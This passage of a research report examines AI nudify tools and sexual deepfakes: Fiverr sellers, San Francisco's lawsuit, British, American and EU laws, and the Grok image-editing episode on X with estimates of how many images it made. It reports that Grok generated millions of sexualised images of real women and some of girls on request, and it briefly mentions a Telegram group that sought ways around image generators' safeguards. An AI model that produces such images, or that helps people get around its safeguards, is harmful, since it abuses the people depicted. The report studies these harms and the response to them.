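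Sellers get a lot of promotion without paying Meta. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 3,674 accounts on X had posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times in about five months, often with identical wording. Spam accounts have also posted such messages under photographs of women and, in one case, of a visibly underage girl. On TikTok, some apparently ordinary users recommended nudify tools in videos, and a few said they got free credits for each video.

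### Made to order on Fiverr

Someone who doesn't trust an app can hire a person instead. In a study presented at the NDSS security symposium, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman looked for sellers of AI-made sexual images on Fiverr, a large freelance marketplace. They collected listings through keyword searches, the site's index of pages and links between listings, then used a language model to confirm which were sexually explicit.

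The final sample had 593 listings, or "gigs", for sexual material and 1,028 from other categories for comparison, some involving AI and some not. Of the sellers of sexual material, 74.9% had joined Fiverr in 2025, and new sellers were arriving at a consistently higher rate than in any comparison group. The increase therefore doesn't just reflect equally fast growth across Fiverr or among its AI sellers.

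A high share of recent sellers could reflect turnover rather than growth. If Fiverr regularly removes sellers who break its rules, most of those left at any moment will be recent arrivals, even in a market that isn't growing. Comparing them with sellers of logos or translations doesn't resolve this, because those sellers have little reason to fear removal. Repeated counts over several months would show whether the number of listings was rising.

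The study found features that could be used for deepfakes in 82.8% of the 593 listings, which is not the same as the share that made sexual deepfakes. More than half of the sellers (54.2%) aimed their work at OnlyFans, where people sell access to their own sexual content, and 24.1% at Fanvue, a similar site. Some of their customers presumably wanted altered pictures of themselves, or pictures of an invented woman to sell. But the same service works just as well on a photograph of a colleague, and a seller can't easily tell whether a photograph shows the customer or someone else.

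Dawoud and colleagues also found sellers offering to train a custom sexually explicit model or LoRA, a service they believe nobody had documented before on such a marketplace. Customers who buy one don't need the teachers on 4chan or the ready-made files on Civitai. One person interviewed by Mink and colleagues had done a similar job for a client. Once the seller delivers the file, the customer can make any number of images at home, even if the seller's account is closed.

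Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and most of these sellers joined Fiverr that year. Some may have moved there because of the ban, but a yearly figure doesn't show whether they arrived before or after it, and many of the models they offer may be of invented people, which the ban didn't cover. Fiverr has the month each seller joined, which would be a first check.

Fiverr also has more control over its sellers than a web host has over a nudify site, because it runs the search that customers use to find them and handles the payments. Three outside researchers found the study's 593 listings largely by searching the site, and Fiverr's rules on pornography and deepfakes already prohibited 87.6% of them, or about 520.

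## Lawsuits, blocks and bans against nudify services

Apple, Google, Meta and Fiverr all had rules against nudify tools, but sellers kept getting past them. Since 2024, governments have tried to stop the sellers with a civil lawsuit in San Francisco, fines and a new criminal offence in Britain, a federal law in the United States and a ban across the European Union. Officials have mostly counted closed sites, and almost nobody has counted customers, so the results are hard to judge.

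### San Francisco's lawsuit

In the summer of 2024, a Spanish juvenile court gave 15 pupils a year's probation over AI-made nudes of girls at their school. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool used to make the images was still online. That August, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of the 16 most visited nudify sites rather than the people who used them.

Victims can rarely bring such a case themselves. The images carry no marks that lead back to a particular site, as Chiu's deputy explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024), so a woman who finds a fake nude of herself doesn't know whom to sue. The city didn't have to trace individual images, because its complaint targeted the business of selling them. It relied on California's Unfair Competition Law as well as state and federal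 laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography.

On June 2, 2025, San Francisco City Attorney Chiu's office announced in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) that ten of the most visited sites were "offline or no longer accessible in California". Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two sites, was the first defendant to settle. It accepted a permanent court order against running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000.

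Progress then slowed. Eight months later, Chiu gave an update to Mantzarlis (2026), reported in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. The number of closed sites had risen only from ten to 11, while the number covered by the lawsuit had grown from 16 to 22. A second defendant had settled. The city expected default judgments, which a court grants when a defendant fails to respond, against at least three companies, and was still trying to deliver the legal papers to another defendant.

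Chiu said the 11 sites had closed "at least in California", which could mean that they had gone offline or that they were only blocking users in California. A site that only blocks Californians can keep selling to everyone else, including Californians who use software to disguise their location. The city has not published how many of the 11 sites did each.

Some domain registrars and registries, which sell and administer web addresses, helped the city take sites down even though they were not part of the case. An operator can buy a new address cheaply, but customers who had saved the old one would have to find the site again.

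Nobody has published traffic figures for the sued sites before and after they closed. Indicator found that visits to ten of the largest specialist sites rose 4% in the six months to October 2025, a period that includes the June announcement. This gives no sign that demand fell, but it doesn't show that the lawsuit failed, because when a large site closes, the next largest takes its place in the top ten.

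Legal experts warned that the lawsuit could prompt free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). The lawsuit has left that constitutional question open, because courts don't rule on contested arguments in settlements or default judgments.

### Britain's age checks and its offence of supplying tools

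Ofcom (2025), Britain's communications regulator, also took action against Itai Tech, one of the three companies that Chiu expected to lose by default. That November, it fined the company £50,000 under the Online Safety Act for showing pornography without checking visitors' ages, plus £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. The age-check duty does not address undressing people without their consent, so a site with good age checks could have met it and kept operating.

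Itai Tech ignored Ofcom's questions, but it blocked British visitors soon after the investigation opened, and Ofcom took the block into account when it set the fine. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* confirmed that the site was unreachable from a British internet address, though the block may not be permanent.

Few other nudify sites had blocked British visitors by spring. On April 1, 2026, 163 of the 181 sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list still opened in Britain. The other 18 (10%) may have been blocking British visitors, though some may have been offline.

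British criminal law has moved from targeting people who share images towards targeting people who sell the tools. The London law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, a sexual deepfake, and that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create one or ask someone else to create one. The 2025 Act's offences took effect on February 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*.

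The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it a crime, from June 29, 2026, to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for creating fake intimate images or making them easier to create. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company directors who consent to the offence are personally liable.

A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence covers nudify websites and Telegram bots. It also seems to cover a LoRA of a real woman that someone offers for making nudes. A guide could count too, since it makes the images easier to create, though a court would have to decide how broadly to read the wording.

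Prosecutors need to show that a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would think the tool was for making such images, but they don't have to prove the seller's intent. A developer therefore can't avoid liability just by calling an undressing app a photo editor. The offence applies whether or not the people in the pictures consented. Consent matters only as part of a defence, in which the accused must prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without it.

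The law's main weakness is that most operators are abroad. It covers British nationals and companies acting in other countries, so it could apply to the busy site with a company registration in England. Prosecutors would have much more trouble with a foreign operator selling to British customers from overseas.

The Act is more lenient toward web hosts, which commit no offence if they didn't know they were storing a nudify tool and remove it promptly once they find out. A host that has received a detailed complaint can no longer claim ignorance, so complaints could become a useful way to get these tools removed. But prosecutors would still have to show that the host had supplied the tool, which is harder when a company only speeds up or protects someone else's site.

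In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), ministers presented the offence to the House of Lords as a ban on nudification tools. The Institute counted 163 reachable sites three months before the offence came into force. That count is a good baseline for measuring the offence's effect, but nobody appears to have repeated it since.

### The Take It Down Act

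American federal law focuses on the images. Since May 19, 2025, the Take It Down Act has made it a crime to knowingly publish a real or AI-made intimate image of someone without their consent, or to threaten to do so. The maximum prison sentence for publishing is two years if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement.

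The Act doesn't cover most of the people in the nudify trade. Someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private hasn't published it, and the operator who sold it probably hasn't either, since only the customer received it. The removal duty covers services that mainly carry users' posts or that regularly publish such images, but not email or internet access providers. A nudify bot with a public gallery, like those Jarvis found on Telegram, might fall under the duty, but one that returns pictures privately probably does not.

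The best-known enforcement has followed the same pattern. In June 2026, American authorities seized the domain names of two sites that showed sexual deepfakes to the public, but neither case closed a tool for making them.

Evidence of the Act's effect is thin. Around the time it passed, activity rose on most of the forum sections that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured, but platforms did not yet have a duty to remove images. Nobody appears to have published how many removal requests platforms have received since May 2026, or how many they have met in time. Even those figures would cover only images that victims had found and reported.

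Britain's 2026 Act also sets a 48-hour limit, and it goes a little further by letting the government create a secure list of abusive images so that platforms can recognise them when someone posts them again, according to UKTech.news' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). Once an image had appeared, the list would spare victims some repeated reporting.

### The European Union's ban

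The European Union has tried to stop the images earlier, by banning the AI systems that make them. National governments added the ban in March 2026 to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in July. Companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply, when the ban began to apply, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

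The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Offering such a system breaks the law in either of these cases:

1. Making such material is what the system is for.
2. The system was not built for it, but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

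The first case describes a nudify site. The second can catch a general image generator whose maker never intended it to undress anyone.

The ban also covers people who use a system for this purpose, but only if they are "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore outside the ban, and national criminal law applies instead. Shultz points out in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that the 27 member states have 27 different sets of rules on this.

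#### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Most of the detail is in the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, which guide courts but don't bind them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces them. Recital 12 lists measures that could count, including:

- removing harmful material from training data and training the model to refuse;
- filtering requests and finished images;
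- detecting abuse and acting on reports of it.

No single measure is compulsory. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers must account for expected workarounds and correct failures that they notice or that others report. The word "demonstrably" matters most in practice, because a company needs evidence that its filter works.

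The provider of a system designed to make intimate images also needs a reliable way to collect the depicted person's consent and prove it later. A checkbox doesn't do this, because the person uploading the photo ticks it and may have every reason to lie. A site could comply by having the person in the picture log in, prove who they are and agree, but few customers of a service that sells nudes of other people would accept that.

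The ban doesn't cover apps that can only put a woman in a bikini, because Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. The Tech Transparency Project counted such apps in its October report on the app stores.

It is less clear how the ban applies to open-weight models. Euronews (2026) reported in May that the provisional deal would make developers of large models build permanent blocks into their software. The final text is milder and requires only measures that are reasonable for the system. Recital 12 also takes open release into account when judging what a developer must do after someone gets around those measures. The AI Act distinguishes an AI system, such as an app, from the model inside it, so the ban may not apply to a bare model file or a LoRA on a sharing site. The British offence is broader on this point because it covers information in electronic form.

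Even a developer who offers a complete system can dispute what counts as a "significant technical modification". Adding a LoRA takes a few clicks, while training one takes some effort, and a court could count both, only the training, or neither.

#### The fine for a small company

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the limit at the lower of the two amounts, so a nudify operator with sales of €2 million a year would face at most €140,000, not far above the $100,000 that Briver agreed to pay in California.

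The fine is therefore a much greater threat to a large company that is careless with its image generator than to the operators who prompted the law. An order to stop would hurt those operators more, but enforcers would have to find them first, and most owners in the industry hide their names. The main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which police unsafe products, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

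#### The first day

Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The EU therefore supplied about a sixth of their traffic, so even a perfectly enforced ban could remove at most about that share unless operators closed their sites everywhere.

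Most of the sites relied on checkboxes or pop-up warnings about consent. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested for other safeguards by uploading a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

The ban protects only identifiable people, so undressing an invented person isn't illegal. But a site that required proof of the depicted person's consent would have had to refuse the test request, because an invented person can't consent. The six sites that produced a nude evidently made no such check. The others may have had one after the payment page, though nothing suggests it.

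The test can't show how the sites treat a photograph of a real woman. Using one without her consent would repeat the abuse, so the two researchers propose a legal safe harbour for tests with donated pictures. They would also accept giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads.

One morning is too short to judge a law, and regulators had hardly had time to act. The audit does show that the largest operators had not left the EU despite more than four months' notice. The traffic data also show no sign that earlier laws shrank the market. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to ten of the largest sites in October 2025, about a quarter of the 2026 figure. Part of the increase probably reflects a different selection of sites, so the real growth was probably less than fourfold.

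### Legislators in countries with and without laws

The best evidence that laws deter people comes from a study of politicians. Shultz, who also worked on the audit, searched about two dozen sites that host deepfakes for the names of roughly 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies and found dozens of them. Being a woman was by far the strongest predictor of appearing on the sites, and legislators in countries with explicit laws against sexual deepfakes were less likely to appear. Shultz calls this a "mild deterrence effect" and describes the results as preliminary.

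Unlike age and sex, the law is the same for every legislator in a country, so the comparison of laws rests on eight countries rather than 2,200 people. One country without a law could produce much of the difference if it happened to have several heavily targeted politicians.

The countries also differ in other ways. Politicians from large English-speaking countries are better known to an international audience, and a site's users are more likely to make fakes of people they recognise. Countries that pass such laws may already have stronger norms against abusing women, which could explain both the laws and the smaller number of fakes.

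It is also unclear whose behaviour the law would have changed. A country's law mainly deters people who live there, but a fake of a Danish minister could come from anywhere. Deterrence is a good explanation only if most makers live in the same country as their targets, and a search for names can't show where the makers live.

A law could also reduce the number of names that a search like this one finds without deterring anyone from making fakes, because victims might find it easier to get pages removed or taken out of search engines. That would still help the women concerned, but it would be an argument for better removal procedures rather than tougher penalties.

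Knowing when each fake was uploaded would resolve much of this uncertainty. Researchers could compare the same country before and after its law took effect, with countries whose laws didn't change as a control group. The result would still apply mainly to public figures on deepfake sites, not to the schoolgirls and colleagues whose photos people upload to nudify tools.

### Operators and the companies they depend on

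No published study has measured whether pressure on hosts, sign-in providers and payment companies has had longer-lasting effects than action against operators, partly because some of that pressure was never applied. Most of the sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis studied in 2025 relied on Cloudflare or Amazon, and Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the biggest sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google in December 2026. Neither company had stopped serving these sites as a group, so nobody knows how long the sites would stay offline without them.

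Payment companies have gone furthest. Most of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied in 2024 didn't take cards, and in 2026 operators were still disguising cryptocurrency payments as card payments. They wouldn't need to if card companies had relented, so the refusal seems to have lasted for years. The refusal has made the business harder to run but hasn't ended it.

The main evidence for targeting hosts is MrDeepFakes, which closed after losing a service provider, though there may have been other reasons. The operator Briver is under a permanent court order, while a company that only blocks users in one country or state can lift the block in minutes.

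Officials are nonetheless turning to the intermediaries. After suing operators, San Francisco sent letters to Apple and Google in July 2026, Tate reported. On the day the EU ban began, the European Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).

San Francisco already has much of the information needed to compare enforcement actions properly. Its lawyers know which of the 22 sites in its lawsuit settled, which lost a domain name and which only blocked Californians. Researchers could combine the dates of those events with monthly traffic estimates to see how many visits each kind of action removed and for how long. They would also have to look for replacement sites under new names, or they would count an action as a success when the operator had reopened at another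 address.

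## Grok's image editing on X

Nudify sellers depend on several other companies, but in December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already had an image editing tool, a supply of photos and an audience. It makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where users can mention Grok's public account in a reply and get an answer in the same thread. By late December, Grok could answer with an edited version of a stranger's photograph.

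### Making and publishing in one step

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps people once took to make and spread a sexual deepfake: finding a tool, uploading a picture of the target, generating the fake in private, and posting it somewhere else. On X, the tool is part of the platform, the picture is usually there already, and the result is a public post.

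When making a fake and posting it were separate steps, people had time to lose interest or reconsider, and the site where they tried to post it could block the upload. On X, the fake appeared immediately, often beneath the woman's own post, where her friends and followers would see it.

The public requests also served as a guide. Beginners on 4chan needed tutorials and teachers, but anyone reading an X thread could see which request had produced a picture and copy the wording. Nobody has measured how many people learned this way.

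### How the trend began

People were asking Grok to undress women before the practice became widespread. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, begins its timeline in August 2025, when xAI launched a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website. X users increasingly asked Grok's account to undress people, and the requests escalated throughout December. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that xAI added an "edit image" button late that month and that a flood of complaints followed.

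Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (December 31, 2025) traces the trend to adult-content creators. Some had asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising, and almost immediately other users made similar requests about women who hadn't consented. The creators may well have shown a large audience what the tool could do, but Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI images, had no dated counts to support its account. If AI Forensics is right about the earlier requests, the creators popularised a practice that already existed.

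On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day. His post probably wasn't the only cause of the increase, since the edit button was only days old and the trend was already spreading.

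Thousands of ordinary users took part. For the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1. About 8,500 users had requested them, an average of just over two images each. Only three in ten of these users had a profile picture that showed a face, and software classed 83% of that group as male.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. More than 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. These figures don't show that nearly all image requests targeted strangers, because they cover every kind of mention, including questions and fact-checks. Only about a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Some targets were teenagers who had asked Grok for an innocent picture of themselves, for example as a ballerina. Other users then replied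 with sexual requests about the same girls, and Grok produced those images too.

Telegram groups seem to have played a smaller part. According to Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, a 404 Media reporter had been following one group that looks for ways around image generators' safeguards for a couple of years, so the group predates the craze. Ordinary X users didn't need its methods because simple requests worked.

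Such groups probably mattered more on Grok's separate app and website, which could produce far more explicit material. WIRED examined videos made there, using links that Google had indexed or people had shared on a deepfake pornography forum. The videos shared on the forum had moved from a mainstream product to a fringe community, the reverse of the usual direction.

### Counting the images

The most quoted estimate, three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The Center multiplied that share by the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in the period and got 3,002,712.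 It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which it scaled up to an estimate of more than 23,000 across the period.

Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

The Center's definition creates more uncertainty than its sampling. It counted images of people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, without considering whether they had consented. The count would include a sexual image that an adult creator requested of herself, or a holiday photo of someone in swimwear in which only the background had been changed. The number of sexual deepfakes was therefore almost certainly below three million, but nobody has measured how far below.

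The New York Times used a narrower definition, and its estimate was similar in scale. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. One model identified images of women and the other judged whether an image was sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

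The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, while the Center's estimate works out to about 270,000 a day.

The Center's figure for children, 23,000 images, is an estimate that includes images of children in swimwear, not all of which would meet a legal definition of abuse material. Vergnolle (2026) overstates it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writing that users made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Bouchaud checked by hand the images in which software had judged someone to be 18 or under and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the 20,000 images, compared with 0.5% in the Center's sample,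 though the samples come from mostly different days and the studies used different definitions. Even the lower share would mean about 7,000 such images among 4.6 million.

Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes in 2023. The comparison gives an idea of scale, but the MrDeepFakes videos were pornographic and made by people with some skill, while many of Grok's pictures were edited to show someone in a bikini.

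### What X changed in January

On January 9, 2026 (January 8 according to Conger and colleagues), X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that non-subscribers could still make pictures in the separate Grok app.

On January 14, X announced that users, including paying subscribers, could no longer get Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to DW.

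AI Forensics found that about half the images in its sample from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal clothing, but by January 13 and 14 fewer than 10% did. Over the same period, the share of images made by paying users rose from 22% to nearly all. Conger and colleagues report that limiting access to paying users greatly reduced the total number of images, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen by an even larger proportion than their share did.

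The share had already fallen before X announced its new safeguards. X may have switched on filters early, or the craze may have been fading. The paid limit could explain the lower share only if free users had been making more sexual requests than subscribers, and nobody has published that comparison. Early filters seem the most likely explanation, and AI Forensics also interprets the fall as a sign of new safeguards.

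Conger and colleagues found that after mid-January, Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in other close-fitting clothes. The safeguards also didn't cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED still found explicit deepfakes there months later, although some of the researchers it interviewed thought the filters had reduced undressing content.

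X left many of the earlier images online. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find sexualised images from December on the platform in late March.

### Requests and results after the restrictions

The Institute searched X for posts that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. It found over 428,000 posted between November 2025 and April 1, 2026, most of them from the end of December to January 11. More than 33,000 were posted in February and more than 15,000 in March, so the daily average fell from about 1,200 to about 500.

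If Grok made anything like three million sexualised images in 11 days, people made far more than 428,000 requests in five months, so the search must have missed most of them. The counts are a better guide to the trend than to the total, but even the trend is uncertain, because users who learned to word their requests differently would disappear from the results.

Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still producing what these users asked for, although the Institute wrote that it "appears to have stopped." In late 2025, they had asked X for access to data that EU law lets researchers request, and X declined. They then set up ten accounts, which probably broke X's rules, and used them to check Grok's public replies at random times from February 19 to March 27, collecting 2,039,067 conversations.

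The team narrowed these down in several steps:

1. Grok had posted an image in 51,477 of the conversations, or 2.5%. The team could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041 of them.
2. An open-weight AI model that can read both text and pictures flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexual image of a real person and received one.
3. One person reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526. The team used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to look at the material.
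4. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture and so may have consented. That left 1,469.

These numbers give a rate of 2.94% to 3.05% of the conversations in which Grok made an image, and 0.072% to 0.075% of all conversations, or about one in 1,350. The second rate is much lower because most people on X ask Grok for text. The 3% figure is better for judging the image feature. For women on X, the total number of images matters more than either percentage. The study's data can't be used to estimate that total because nobody outside the company knows what fraction of Grok's conversations the ten accounts saw, so the 1,526 cases are a minimum for those 37 days.

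#### How firm the 3% is

The true rate could be higher, up to 5.8% if all 1,436 conversations with missing pictures contained a sexual deepfake. That is very unlikely, but X or the users may have deleted the worst images first.

The software may also have missed more cases than the study suggests. It caught over 98% of the true cases in a test on 200 conversations, but it had already flagged half of those conversations. In the full set, unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones by 18 to one. If one in a hundred of the unflagged conversations involved a sexual deepfake, there would be about 470 more cases, and the rate would be 4%.

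The sample also underrepresents busy hours, because each check returned about 20 recent conversations however busy X was. If users made more sexual requests at those times, the study would underestimate the rate.

#### Who asked, and for whom

A few users accounted for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, or 4.2% of those who had asked Grok for an image. The 170 of them who had made more than one confirmed request were responsible for 56.2% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 309 cases, or one in five. The true concentration is probably greater, because the sample will have missed other requests from some of the people who appear in it only once.

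Most of the requests involved clothing. Users asked Grok to remove it or expose more of the body in 42.2% of requests, and asked for swimwear in only 5.2%. X's January announcement had named bikinis, and "bikini" had been among the most common words in the late-December requests that Bouchaud collected. The low share for swimwear fits a filter that worked best on the best-known kind of request.

Four in five of the people targeted were women, judging by appearance. The study also reports that 22.7% were private individuals. It describes this figure as conservative because the software may have put some private people in other categories, but the software could also have labeled some content creators as private. Its labels for people's public roles were only 52% accurate, so the figure is too unreliable to show whether Grok's users targeted private women more or less often than users of other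 sites did.

### Why the study can't measure the restrictions' effect

Fontana and colleagues began collecting data five weeks after X's second change and have no similar data from before it. They say they can't tell whether abuse had risen or fallen. If 3% of image conversations met their definition after the change, that would be a 90% reduction from an early January rate of 30%, a 50% reduction from a rate of 6%, and no change from a rate of 3%.

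The number of sexual deepfakes could have fallen sharply even if their share of Grok's images stayed the same. Grok's account posted about 490,000 images a day in early January. If the paid limit had cut that to a hypothetical 50,000, a steady 3% share would mean 1,500 sexual deepfakes a day instead of 14,700.

The January estimates can't serve as the missing baseline, because each one counted something different.

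| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 and 14 | Images of people in minimal clothing | Under 10% |
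| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexual image of a real person and received one | 2.94% to 3.05% |

Only the two AI Forensics measurements, in the first and fourth rows, measure the same thing at different times. The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the problem shrank. For example, someone who posts a beach photo and asks for a sunset behind it could count in the second row but not in the last.

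X could answer much of this from its own records by applying the same definition to images from before and after each change. It could also compare countries. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing in all countries, but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they are illegal. If the number of these generated images fell as much in countries without the block, the block probably did not cause the drop.

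### The investigations

Officials reacted within days. French authorities opened an inquiry on January 2. By January 6, Fortune (2026) had reported criticism or calls for an investigation from the EU, France, India, Malaysia and Brazil. On January 8 the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. California's attorney general opened one on January 14, and the Commission announced its own on January 26.

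After X's second change, the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its case open.

The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, shows that the regulator had not yet issued even a provisional finding against X. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without verified ages could see some age-restricted pornography in certain conditions. X fixed this problem, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on whether X had protected people in Britain from illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

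The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On December 3, 2026, Vergnolle still described the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. The Act seems to fit X well, since Fontana and colleagues found abuse throughout their study period rather than in a single burst. But AI Forensics points out that the Act does not currently cover Grok's own website and app, which the EU's new ban on nudification systems might reach. The Act was also written for platforms that carry what users post, but xAI runs the Grok account that makes and posts these images.

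### One company's decision against many takedowns

X's changes to Grok are the clearest sign that a company can do more by changing its own product than others can by removing what that product makes. The share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from half to under a tenth within about two weeks. By comparison, San Francisco's lawsuit took 18 months to close 11 nudify sites, at least in California.

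Removing images one at a time could not have kept up with the peak, when the Center's estimate implies about 270,000 sexualised images a day. A woman also has to find an image before she can report it. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity after three weeks, while copyright complaints about similar images led to quick removals.

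However, X was mostly undoing a problem it had created. It had launched the edit button, and its owner had publicised what Grok could do. A company's decisions can increase abuse as well as reduce it, and the first decision here, to release the tool without adequate safeguards, mattered most.

X also acted under outside pressure. It announced the January 14 safeguards two days after Ofcom opened its case, and after two countries had blocked Grok and several governments had threatened to suspend the service. These pressures overlapped too much to show which of them worked, but the speed of X's response suggests that it was more worried about losing access to a country than about a fine that might be years away.

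The measured fall also covers only Grok's public account. People who moved to Grok's app or website could make more explicit images, which outsiders can't count because they aren't public by default. Moving abuse out of public view helps the women targeted, since fewer people see the images and they don't appear beneath the women's own posts, but it doesn't prevent the images from being made.

Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* says that X also carried posts advertising tools for undressing a neighbour or acquaintance, and that X blocked research into the problem. Some users whom X turned away from Grok may have followed these advertisements to nudify sites. Researchers could check by comparing daily visits to the largest of these sites before and after January 9 and 14, although the publicity about Grok may also have increased visits.

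In March, X could still have easily suspended users who repeatedly made sexual deepfakes with Grok. Only paying subscribers could use Grok's image feature on X by then, so the company could identify the account, and usually the payment method, behind each request. On January 3, Musk had said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Yet nine users made a fifth of the confirmed sexual deepfakes that Fontana and colleagues found. Suspending those nine after their first few requests would have prevented many of their images, unless they had paid for new accounts.

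## Criminal chatbots and AI use on cybercrime forums

In mid-2023, sellers on hacking forums began offering chatbots that would write malware and scam emails on request. Most of these early products closed or faded, and forum members turned to mainstream chatbots. If the criminal products had followed the same path as nudify tools, cheap versions would by now be helping large numbers of beginners commit crimes that once took skill.

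### WormGPT and its imitators

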